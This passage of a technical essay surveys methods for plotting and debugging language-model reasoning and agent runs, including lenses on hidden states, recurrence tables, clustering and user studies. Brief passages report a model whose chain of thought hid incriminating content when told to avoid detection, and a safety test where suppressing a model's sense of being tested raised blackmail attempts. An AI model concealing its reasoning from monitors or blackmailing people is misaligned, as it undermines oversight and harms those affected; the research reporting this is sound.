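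*Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up silently over many sentences. It has the model continue many times from different points in the reasoning and compares the final answers, which requires no access to hidden states. A builder can also use hints to test a plot by running the same questions with and without them. If the answers change but the two sets of paths overlap, the plot cannot show that kind of influence.

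Newer models will not necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It concluded that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

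### Putting words to a hidden state

Hidden states may contain information that the text omits, but a dot's position does not show what that information is. Other methods turn a hidden state into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After its last layer, the model normally uses a fixed matrix W to convert the hidden state into predictions of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a list of the most likely tokens. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that intermediate states already resemble predictions of the next token. The method works well in late layers but less reliably in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same concept in different coordinates.

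Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this difference in July 2026 with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J, and the readout is:

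lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The function norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The words at the top of the resulting list are those the hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. With the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A plot of the same states would show a path through the layers, but nobody could tell from it that one point stood for 21.

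To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped them for others. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens but not in the text. When the researchers swapped its direction for that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, the swap produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

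They also compared changes of equal size. In a task where the model thinks of an item and then names it, they split each concept's vector into a part made of the lens's word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent, although it held about 93 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

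The word directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, so a PCA plot may leave out much of what the model uses in its reasoning.

However, the model does not always use a word that the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, among other languages, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model reported that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same information at the same layer can therefore determine the output in one task and have no effect in another, so a causal test on one task does not show whether the model uses the information in a different task.

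The lens's main advantage for an inspector is that it can suggest what to test. In a safety exercise, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read an invented scenario in which it could commit blackmail. When the directions for these words were removed, the model called the scenario a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. A plot might have clustered these runs together, but it would not have suggested which directions to remove.

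The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Showing ten words at each of 25 layers for 100 tokens also produces 25,000 words, so someone looking for "panic" or "secret" may find it by chance. Choosing the search words before looking at the output reduces that risk. People can also use the plot to find unusual steps among thousands, then use the lens to add words to the few they decide to inspect.

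### Using a plot without a causal claim

Zhou and colleagues describe their landscapes as an after-the-fact analysis that never alters the model's reasoning. On this view, a plot summarises the model's behaviour. If runs that settle early are wrong more often, an engineer can use that pattern, whatever its cause, to choose which runs to read or which answers to discard.

One experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this position. They made the model write another step whenever it was about to give its answer, which lowered accuracy by 1.59 points. When they added the step only to the 12.3 per cent of solutions that a correctness predictor had flagged, accuracy rose by 0.91 points. Among the flagged solutions, the extra step corrected 26 of the 90 wrong ones and made 14 right ones wrong. Adding a step to a random 12.3 per cent would have lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, so the predictor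 was useful even if the model never uses the signal the predictor detects. But such a signal can fail without warning when the questions change, as the length probe did, so it needs regular checks against new runs.

Plots should be tested because people rarely use them only to predict what a model will do; they also use them to explain why it does it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, say that larger models converge faster because their broader knowledge leads to more confident solutions. That may be true, but the plot would show the same smooth path towards an answer if larger models simply stated their answers earlier in the text.

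The behavioural view is right for choosing what to read, and running a causal test first would waste effort. A claim that the model "commits" to an answer at a certain step needs more evidence. One way to test it is to cut the run at that step and let the model continue many times, for example 50. If 48 continuations end in the same answer, the model had largely settled on it by then, but showing that it settled at that step requires the same check a few steps earlier. If the continuations split evenly among three answers, the model had not settled, even if the step's dot was close to one of those answers on the plot.

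## Plotting a whole agent run

An agent run mixes the model's own words with text from tools, and it may span several contexts and agents. Builders have less evidence to guide them in plotting whole runs than in plotting single answers. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied agents' hidden states directly, but they used one small model in runs of about ten steps. Most other work on agents uses text embeddings or named behaviours.

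### Thoughts, calls and results

The thought, call and result in a single step can differ greatly in length. For example, a step might have a 40-token thought, a 20-token call that opens a file, and 1,940 tokens of file contents. The thought and call together then make up only 3 per cent of an average over all the tokens. If the agent opens the file once to find a bug and again to copy its layout, the dots for those two steps will nearly coincide, so the plot will show which file was open but not what the agent was trying to do.

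The remedy is to embed thoughts, calls and results separately. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested part of this idea in *Divergent Paths*. They ran three models 50 times per task on customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and kept the tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They embedded each action (the agent's message and its tool calls) as one vector and each result as another. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on about two thirds of the runs and used them to predict the outcomes of the rest. The table gives the AUC of the better of two classifiers, averaged over the three models.

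| Benchmark | Actions only | Results only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Function calling | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Every comparison is between runs of the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain these results, though it can explain many findings about hidden states. But the classifiers received nearly complete runs, so they may have detected a wrong call that had already determined the outcome. The baselines also do not include a predictor that uses only the number of steps.

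Actions alone predict the outcome almost as well as actions and results together. A builder can therefore plot the calls first, without long files dominating the plot, and then plot the results separately. Thoughts added nothing to the prediction in the one case that Gill and colleagues could test, a Qwen3 model on customer service. The AUC was 0.91 for actions and results, 0.89 for thoughts alone, and 0.91 for all three. A plot of the thoughts is still worth drawing to see what the agent was trying to do, which is a different question from whether it will succeed.

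If one turn contains several tool calls, the builder can treat each call as a step or group them into one step. Gill and colleagues compared the two on some of the function-calling tasks, and the AUCs agreed to within 0.01. Embedding models have a length limit, so long tool results may need to be shortened. Gill and colleagues' software cut function-calling texts at 8,000 characters. Error messages often come at the end of a long output, so it is safer to keep both ends and drop the middle.

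### Context resets and sub-agents

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. When the software replaces older material with a summary, the next hidden state may jump even though the agent is continuing the same work. A text embedding of the step will not jump, but it won't show that the agent may have lost a fact it needed. With either method, the plot should mark where the replacement happened, for instance by breaking the line and starting the next segment with a different symbol.

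The builder can measure how much of a jump comes from the reset by running the model on the same step twice, once after the original text (if it still fits) and once after the summary, and comparing the two hidden states. If they are about as far apart as the two ends of the visible jump, the reset is enough to explain the jump.

Resets also make hidden states harder to collect. After a reset, the model reads a different text from the full transcript, so one pass over that transcript is no longer enough. The builder has to save the exact context of each segment and run the segments separately.

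An agent may also hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Huo and colleagues give the example of a loan application that takes hundreds of calls across several sub-agents. If the software connects all the steps in time order, it will draw meaningless lines between steps of different agents. Each agent should have its own path, drawn with the same projection. A sub-agent's path can branch off its parent's at the call that started it, and a thin line can lead back to the step where the parent received the result.

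Huo and colleagues describe Graphectory, a system that turns an agent's run into a graph. The nodes are the agent's actions, and the links record their order and how the agent navigated. A graph shows branches and returns clearly, but the distance between two nodes doesn't necessarily reflect how similar the steps are.

### Finding loops without a projection

Suppose a coding agent opens a file (A), reads a test (B), edits the code (C) and runs the test (D), then repeats the last two steps twice, so the run is A B C D C D C D. If repeated steps have almost the same vector, five of the seven moves lie on top of one another, and the plot shows four dots and three lines, exactly like the plot of the shorter run A B C D.

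A table of all pairs of steps keeps them apart. For a distance d and a threshold ε, each cell is:

Rᵢⱼ = 1 if d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

In the table below, ● marks two different steps that match, and ○ marks a step compared with itself.

| | A | B | C | D | C | D | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | ○ | | | | | | | |
| **B** | | ○ | | | | | | |
| **C** | | | ○ | | ● | | ● | |
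| **D** | | | | ○ | | ● | | ● |
| **C** | | | ● | | ○ | | ● | |
| **D** | | | | ● | | ○ | | ● |
| **C** | | | ● | | ● | | ○ | |
| **D** | | | | ● | | ● | | ○ |

The loop appears as a stripe of four matches two places off the diagonal, with a mirror image on the other side. A shorter stripe lies four places off the diagonal, because steps also match the steps from two rounds earlier. If the loop had three steps, the first stripe would be three places off.

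The cosine between successive moves, which Duraipandian and colleagues used, would also reveal this loop, since each move between C and D reverses the one before and gives −1. But a loop through three equally distant steps gives −0.5, which is also the average for independent random points, while the table reveals both kinds of loop.

Such tables come from recurrence quantification analysis, a method for studying how physical and biological systems return to earlier states. *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2018) explains that the method also works on sequences of categories. An agent's steps could therefore be represented by tool names alone, without vectors.

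Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, applied the method to the hidden states of a reasoning model. Two of their measures, which leave out the diagonal itself, are:

determinism = matches on diagonal lines of at least 3 / all matches

laminarity = matches on vertical lines of at least 3 / all matches

They interpret high determinism as repetition and high laminarity as stalling. In the example, four of the six matches above the diagonal lie on a long enough line, so determinism is 0.67 and laminarity is 0. If the agent had instead repeated the same edit, as in A B C C C C C C, both measures would be 0.8. Readers therefore cannot distinguish a loop from a stall by high determinism alone.

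Pham and colleagues used 3,600 written solutions to logic puzzles by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, with one vector per token from the final layer. They computed the measures in windows of 150 tokens and recorded how the measures changed over a solution. A classifier using these features correctly identified which of nine puzzle sizes the model was working on 36.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.0 per cent for a classifier given only the solution's length and 11 per cent for guessing. For predicting whether the answer was correct, length alone did just as well, with 85.6 per cent against 85.0 for the features. They kept all solutions to the same puzzle on one side of the split between training and test data, which makes these figures more trustworthy.

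These are single answers, not agent runs, and the paper does not check its measures against loops that people have found in the text. Its threshold is also poor for finding loops because it always counts the closest 10 per cent of pairs as matches. In the example run, which has 28 pairs, it would keep about three of the six real matches, and it would still report about three in a run of the same length with no repetition. A fixed distance threshold is better for agents. The builder can set it by comparing the distances between pairs that a person considers repeats with those between other pairs.

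The amount of computation is less of a problem for agents if the unit is a step. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, so a solution of 32,000 tokens has about 512 million pairs of tokens, while an agent run of 300 steps has 44,850 pairs of steps.

A stripe does not prove that the agent is stuck, since programmers normally alternate between editing and testing. Separate tables for the calls and the results help show the difference. When the calls repeat, the agent is making progress if fewer tests fail each time, but probably not if the same error keeps coming back. Two agents working in parallel can also produce a false stripe if the software has merged their steps by clock time.

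Exact repetition is even easier to find. *RATIO* (2026) calculates the share of four-token sequences in a text that occur more than once, and uses 80 per cent as one threshold for a loop. This needs no embedding model, but it misses loops in which the agent rewords its thoughts. For an agent run, the calculation should exclude tool results, because reading the same long file twice would raise the share.

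### Labelling steps by their chance of success

Runs can also fail without looping. Kaur and colleagues looked for a more general sign of failure in the hidden states, having observed that a failed run can contain many good steps. In one of their examples, an agent has to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. It searches the right places at first, then tries to use a drawer that does not exist.

They trained Llama-2-7B on expert demonstrations in two text-based simulators, ScienceWorld, which has school science tasks, and AlfWorld, which has household tasks. To value a step, they let the agent continue from that point N times and averaged the final rewards:

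rₜ = (1/N) Σ (reward of continuation i)

If 8 of 10 continuations succeed and the others earn nothing, the step has a value of 0.8. The researchers then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a set of known ones, called the calibration set. Each new step gets two p-values:

pₛ = (successful calibration steps with this value or lower + 1) / (all successful calibration steps + 1)

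p_f = (failing calibration steps with this value or higher + 1) / (all failing calibration steps + 1)

A small p-value means the step would be unusual in that group. A step counts as a success if pₛ is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and as a failure if p_f is at least 0.1 and pₛ is below 0.1. The table shows three invented steps, with 19 calibration steps in each group.

| Value | Successful steps this low | pₛ | Failing steps this high | p_f | Label |
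|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Success |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 | None |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 14 | 15/20 = 0.75 | Failure |

With this threshold, the method mislabels at most 10 per cent of successful steps and at most 10 per cent of failing steps. This guarantee holds only if new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, so it does not cover unfamiliar tasks. The method also requires someone to label the calibration steps as successful or failing beforehand. If they label each step by the outcome of the whole run, they reintroduce the problem that the method is meant to solve.

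Finally, Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer and time step on the hidden state of the last token. The next table gives the probes' accuracy at layer 16, in per cent. It starts at step 2 because the agent's first reply is always "OK".

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
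| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 100 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| AlfWorld | 95 | 90 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

Across the four reported layers, accuracy ranges from 83 to 100 per cent on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, from 50 to 100 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and from 60 to 95 per cent in AlfWorld. Kaur and colleagues conclude that success and failure are linearly separable in the agent's hidden states. They suggest that AlfWorld is harder because it rewards the agent only at the end, while ScienceWorld also rewards sub-goals, which makes its step values more precise.

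Each figure seems to rest on very few test cases. Every AlfWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5 per cent, as it would be with 20 cases, and an accuracy of 75 per cent on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 points. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks at step 10, one layer scores 50 per cent and the other three score 100, a difference that could come from a single case. The test sets contain 360 familiar and 165 unfamiliar tasks, so these figures apparently leave out most of their steps, possibly because steps with middling values get no label. The probes would then have been tested only on the clear cases, while a plot has to show all the steps.

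The F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections in one number, raise another doubt. The paper seems to have swapped them between the two ScienceWorld test sets, because it reports an F1 of 0.67 for a probe with 100 per cent accuracy, which must have an F1 of 1. If the scores are swapped back, the probes at step 8 on unfamiliar tasks have 75 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.86. A probe that labels every step a success would get the same scores if three quarters of the steps were successes.

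The probes may also detect easy tasks rather than good steps. The agent's chance of success from step t on, rₜ, depends mostly on the task at the start of a run. In both simulators, the probes are most accurate at step 2, when the agent has hardly done anything. If they were detecting the effects of its actions, we would expect their accuracy to rise during the run. A better label for a single step is the change in value, rₜ − rₜ₋₁. If the chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the step has probably done harm, but the method may still label it a success.

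The researchers also tried steering the agent by pushing its hidden state slightly, at step 3 in ScienceWorld, along the direction from failing to successful runs. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about four of the 360 tasks. They call this result preliminary but competitive with more resource-intensive methods, which gained 2.8 to 6.8 points on the same tests. They report no control with random pushes, and neither do Sun and colleagues for their path correction.

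The step values may be more useful than the probes to someone building an agent. A chart of rₜ against step number needs no projection and shows where a run's prospects fell. However, the environment has to be restored before each continuation, which is possible in a simulator but not when the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Clustering many runs

With hundreds of runs, even well-drawn paths overlap too much to follow, so several research groups have sorted steps or runs into clusters instead. Gill and colleagues join the vector of each action to the vector of its result, then group the steps from all runs of a task with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing their number in advance. Steps that fit no cluster go into one group of outliers. Each run then becomes a sequence of cluster numbers.

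Their diagram of 100 attempts at a customer-service task has a column for each of the first 30 steps. Each bar in a column is a cluster, and its height shows how many runs are in it. Its colour shifts from red to green as the share of those runs that succeeded rises, and thin lines follow individual runs from column to column. The clusters don't need names. The colour of a small cluster can mislead. If half of all runs succeed and a cluster is unrelated to the outcome, five runs that pass through it will still all succeed or all fail about one time in 16.

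Gill and colleagues tested the clusters by using them to predict outcomes. A classifier that knew only which clusters a run had visited, and how often, did about as well as one that also knew which cluster followed which. Order clearly helped in one of nine combinations of model and benchmark. This does not prove that order is irrelevant, because a classifier may be unable to learn much from it with only about 33 training runs per task. Still, anyone building a plot that joins steps with lines should check whether the lines add useful information.

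A run's outcome is partly predictable before the run ends. Gill and colleagues trained a network across many tasks and let it stop a run when its confidence in either success or failure was at least 90 per cent. It stopped 45 per cent of customer-service runs, and its predictions were correct for 84 per cent of those. It stopped 37 per cent of function-calling runs, and its predictions were correct for 90 per cent of those. In medical diagnosis, its accuracy was close to chance.

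Some systems use features of the agent's behaviour instead of text embeddings. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) describes 126 combinations of coding-agent software and language model by 16 such features, including which actions they take, when they take them, and how errors spread. An error rate alone may not distinguish an agent that recovers quickly from one whose errors pile up. Each feature is a median over hundreds of runs, so the clusters are stable but can't be used to identify a particular faulty run.

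Other systems describe behaviours in words, so the groups come with names:

- *Gym-Anything* (2026) derives short descriptions of recurring behaviour from 2,981 runs of agents that operate ordinary software, then compares passed and failed runs. Obstacles such as failed logins took up 23 per cent of the steps in failed runs and 4 per cent in passed ones.
- *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) builds a codebook of behaviours and tests whether it helps to detect failures. Successful coding runs tended to obtain evidence by running code before they changed anything.
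- *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) attaches a quotation from the run to each label, so a reader can check it. In one failed run, four labels together revealed an agent that knew it should verify its work, could not, and submitted it anyway.

Comparing passed and failed runs can be misleading if they differ in length. *Gym-Anything* also reports how many runs show a behaviour at least once, and switching to other tools appears in 38 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of passed ones. Longer runs give a behaviour more chances to appear, so one with a 1 per cent chance at each step will appear in about 10 per cent of 10-step runs and 39 per cent of 50-step runs. Task difficulty also affects the comparison. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the usual link between long runs and failure reversed once they controlled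 for difficulty. Aligning runs by the share completed, as phase alignment does for short answers, would not fix the comparison, because a long loop can fill most of a run.

An investigation can require far more sorting than any of these studies did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, used a classifier to assign each message to one category and plotted the number of messages in each category per hour. They also drew a timeline for each agent, coloured by the agent's stage of involvement, and a tree showing who had given assignments to 30 randomly chosen agents.

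The classifier was especially unreliable at telling two of the categories apart, so Wijk and colleagues merged them. Builders can check for such confusions before they colour a plot by category. *Wink* (2026), which studies coding agents in everyday use, calibrates its classifiers on human-labelled examples. If the labellers often disagree about which of two categories applies, those categories should share a colour.

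## Debugging with the plot, and whether it helps people

A plot can help a developer decide which of an agent's steps to read, but the developer has to change something and run the agent again to confirm a fault.

### A debugging session

The developer starts with many runs of the same or closely related tasks, because a single path doesn't show what is normal. They colour the runs by outcome and look for a region that contains mostly failed runs, or for a step where some paths diverge from the successful ones. They should do the quicker checks for false patterns, such as redrawing the plot with new seeds, before reading any runs at length.

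The developer then reads the steps in that region and a few steps before it, and writes down a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the agent reads the wrong row of the file". Next, the developer compares the run with successful runs of the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a language model for this comparison, instructing it to find where the runs diverge in both actions and reasoning. Two or three successful runs are better than one. *Failure as a Process* cites evidence that many passing runs succeed through brittle trial and error, so a run can contain the same mistake and still pass.

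Finally, the developer changes one thing at the suspected step and reruns the agent from there. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe VibeTrace, which lets users return to an earlier step of a coding agent's run, correct it and continue without repeating earlier work. They built it after interviewing 12 experienced users, who found that restarting a run threw away good work. Because a model may behave differently on every attempt, the developer needs several reruns with the change and several without it.

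*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites a definition of the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction turns a failure into a success. Correcting a later step may also make the run succeed, but it would leave the original mistake in place.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's monthly sales in euros from a folder of order files, and 30 of 120 runs end with a wrong total. A developer embeds the text of each thought and tool call, plots the embeddings with UMAP and sees two oddities.

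In 18 of the failed runs, the path turns away from the others at step 7. The text of that step shows that the agent opens a table of exchange rates and takes the top row, which has the newest rates, instead of the row for the month in question. In the successful runs, it looks up the right month. The developer supplies the correct row and reruns the agent from step 7, and nearly all the totals are now right.

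The other 12 failed runs enter a tight cluster at step 15, far from everything else, and end there. All the steps in the cluster print long tables of orders. The developer suspects that the tables keep the model from following its instructions and turns off the printing. The new paths stay out of the cluster, so the repair looks successful on the plot, but every total is still wrong.

The developer finds the real fault by noticing that each of these totals is too high by exactly the month's refunds. At step 4, the agent had written "Do not subtract the refunds", while in the successful runs it had written "Subtract the refunds". The two sentences have nearly the same embedding, so the dots for step 4 overlap. The fault led to the cluster because, later in the failed runs, the total did not match a control figure in the folder, and the agent printed the orders to look for the difference.

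| Rerun from | Change | Right totals |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | None | 1 of 10 |
| Step 7 | Correct exchange rates supplied | 9 of 10 |
| Step 15 | None | 0 of 10 |
| Step 15 | Printing turned off | 0 of 10 |
| Step 4 | None | 2 of 10 |
| Step 4 | Instruction to subtract refunds | 9 of 10 |

### What the interface needs

Readers need to be able to open the text behind every dot, including the tool call and its result. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed did not trust summaries written by the agent, which state what it claims to have done but offer no evidence. Short labels still help with scanning. Users surveyed about TraceView, a viewer that draws a program-repair agent's run as a graph, wanted brief summaries on the nodes instead of identifiers such as "T0" (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, *TraceView*, 2026).

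Any structure a model adds should look different from the record of what the agent did. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) make this distinction in *LEDGER*, which describes a system that links an agent's final claims to the files, commands and tests behind them. Software extracts the records by fixed rules, while a model decides how to group and connect them. The researchers warn that these groups and links can be wrong, so the interface keeps the records visible. The same applies to a plot if a model has cut the text into steps or named the clusters.

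The interface also has to show the order of the steps. Step numbers on the selected path and a slider that reveals one step at a time are usually enough. When the user selects a path, the others should fade.

Each plot should list the kind of vector, the layer, the projection method, its parameters and the seed. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) shows how much the parameters can affect experts' rankings of plots. Four experts ranked four unlabelled plots of the same data from best (1) to worst (4), and repeated this for 18 combinations. For t-SNE, the average rank was 2.38 with default settings and 1.46 with settings tuned by a language model. For UMAP, the defaults did slightly better than the tuned settings, with 1.54 against 1.88. A viewer therefore cannot judge the quality of a t-SNE plot from the method's name alone.

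The plot should show users where the projection is poor. The software can compute the recall of each dot's ten nearest neighbours and draw the dot hollow if only one or two of them are true neighbours. Clicking a dot should also list the steps that are truly nearest. A hollow dot would not have helped at step 4 of the invented example, because the vectors themselves were almost identical there.

### Studies with people

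No published study seems to have tested whether an embedding plot of reasoning or agent steps helps people find faults. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues state that Landscape of Thoughts involved no human subjects. The closest evidence comes from tools that arrange steps by order, category or logical connection rather than similarity.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) tested how well people find faults in agent runs. Its debugger shows a coding agent's exchanges with the model and with its tools in two columns, with a one-sentence summary of each message and a history of the changes to the code. Of the 12 participants, all computer science students or doctoral candidates, half used the debugger and half read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one run, then 12 minutes for each of two bugs in the software that controls the agent.

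The two groups scored about the same on the questions, with a median of 67 per cent with the debugger and 64 per cent with the logs. The debugger group found 6 bugs in 10 attempts and the log group found 2 in 12. The researchers left out one debugger user who already knew the agents in the bug tasks. On a seven-point scale, average frustration was 2.4 with the debugger and 5.4 with the logs.

Hutter and Pradel call the difference in bugs found statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug alone (three successes in five against one in six) and about 0.07 for both bugs pooled. Some of the benefit came from extra information rather than the layout. In one task, a tool reported success although the software had never applied the agent's change. The debugger showed that the code had not changed, which was very hard to work out from the logs.

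In a larger study, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned 125 people to one of four explanation formats. Each person judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems, some with planted errors, and had to point out the faulty step in the wrong ones.

| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per question |
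|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 60 |
| Interactive graph of steps | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The graph did best, with a gain of 12.1 points over plain text, but interactive text also gained 7.1 points. All three interactive formats had a summary of the problem, coloured variables and playback buttons. Comparing only the graph with plain text would have made the whole gain look like an effect of the drawing. The solutions also had only four to seven steps, so a reader could check every step. In an agent run of several hundred steps, the reader first has to find which steps to check.

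*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood long reasoning when they read it with a tool called ReTrace. A language model sorts the reasoning into phases and summarizes them, and the tool displays the phases either as nested blocks or along a timeline. Each of the 18 participants used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. The table gives medians, except in the rows that count people.

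| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a summary of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of reasoning spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| People who judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
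| Ease of the task (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

People improved most at estimating the share of checking, but this is weak evidence of better understanding because both displays showed that share on screen. The time people needed did not differ significantly. People rated the timeline the easiest to use, but with it they were the least likely to find the step where the model became confident. Ratings of ease or effort therefore cannot replace a measure of performance.

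Other studies collected only opinions. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, had 16 people use ReasonDiag, which marks suspected errors in a chain of thought and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. Participants looked for errors in two examples, then rated the tool and gave interviews. The average ratings were 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which nodes were connected. The researchers conclude that the tool helps more than reading plain text, but nobody in the study did the same tasks with plain text, and the paper does not report how many people found the errors.

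The TraceView survey had five participants, all computer science researchers. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for making a run easier to scan and 4 for being able to interpret the graph without guessing, though at least one person gave the latter a 1. Desmond and colleagues report no user study of Agent Trajectory Explorer, and Kim and colleagues present two worked examples without participants. Yan and colleagues report that, in a controlled study, people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with conventional logs.

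These studies make it likely that people read long reasoning more comfortably when a tool divides it up and links each part to its text. They provide no evidence for placing steps by similarity, because none of the tools did that. Felder and colleagues also tried a diagram of dots and connecting lines with four experts, but dropped it before the main study because the lines crossed in long traces and people had to hunt for the next step. Paths on an embedding plot also cross in long traces, so its users have to hunt for the next step too.

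### Search, timelines, summaries and detectors

Plain text search is the alternative that takes the least effort. In the invented example, a search for "refund" would have found step 4 in seconds, but only if the developer had thought to search for it. Search also cannot find a check that the agent never made. A plot can help when nobody knows what to look for. Once the developer has found one suspicious step, though, a ranked list of the nearest steps in the original space is better for finding similar ones.

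A timeline is a better default for a single run. It shows the order of the steps, how long each one took and where the agent repeated itself, all of which are hard to see in a tangled path. With one row per run and a colour for each tool, it can also show a hundred runs at once. A text embedding often shows that two differently worded steps are about the same thing, which a timeline does not.

A language model can also read the runs and report on them. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking work, a model identifies the earliest clearly wrong step in each failed run and describes the mistake. People then help group the descriptions into categories. *Insights Generator* (2026) gives models a hypothesis to test across many runs. It instructs them to provide at least eight pieces of evidence, each with a quotation from a run, and not to draw general conclusions from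 comparisons of fewer than 20 runs. Unlike a plot, this gives developers a written explanation that they can check against the quotations.

Such reports can still identify the wrong step. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* cites a study in which language models located fewer than 15 per cent of decisive errors in multi-agent systems. Newer models may do much better, but a developer should still rerun the agent from the reported step before repairing anything, just as with a step that stands out on a plot.

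The strongest alternative to the plot is an automatic detector that uses the same vectors. It can use every dimension and score each run or step, and developers can measure its error rate on new data. The verifier built on answer scores, for example, works without anyone looking at the landscape. If the detector works on new runs and the developer only wants to know which runs to read first, a list sorted by score is enough.

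Even then, the plot can help people understand the detector. If most flagged steps fall in a region of printed tables, the detector may have learned to detect formatting rather than faults. If the failed runs it missed lie together elsewhere, they may share a fault that was absent from its training examples. Both patterns are only hints. A detector also needs labelled runs to train on, and a team with a new agent may have none. The best reason to use the plot, it seems to me, is that a team can draw it on the first day, before anyone knows which faults to label.

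ReasonDiag shows how a picture can also help users sort out false alarms. In a test on 13 chains of thought, its detector found 80 per cent of the wrong sentences, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, 44 per cent of the false alarms arose when the detector misjudged an early sentence and then flagged later ones that depended on it. The arcs let a user trace these false alarms back to the early sentence and dismiss them together. An embedding plot would not help here because it does not show which steps depend on which.

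### A trial of the plot

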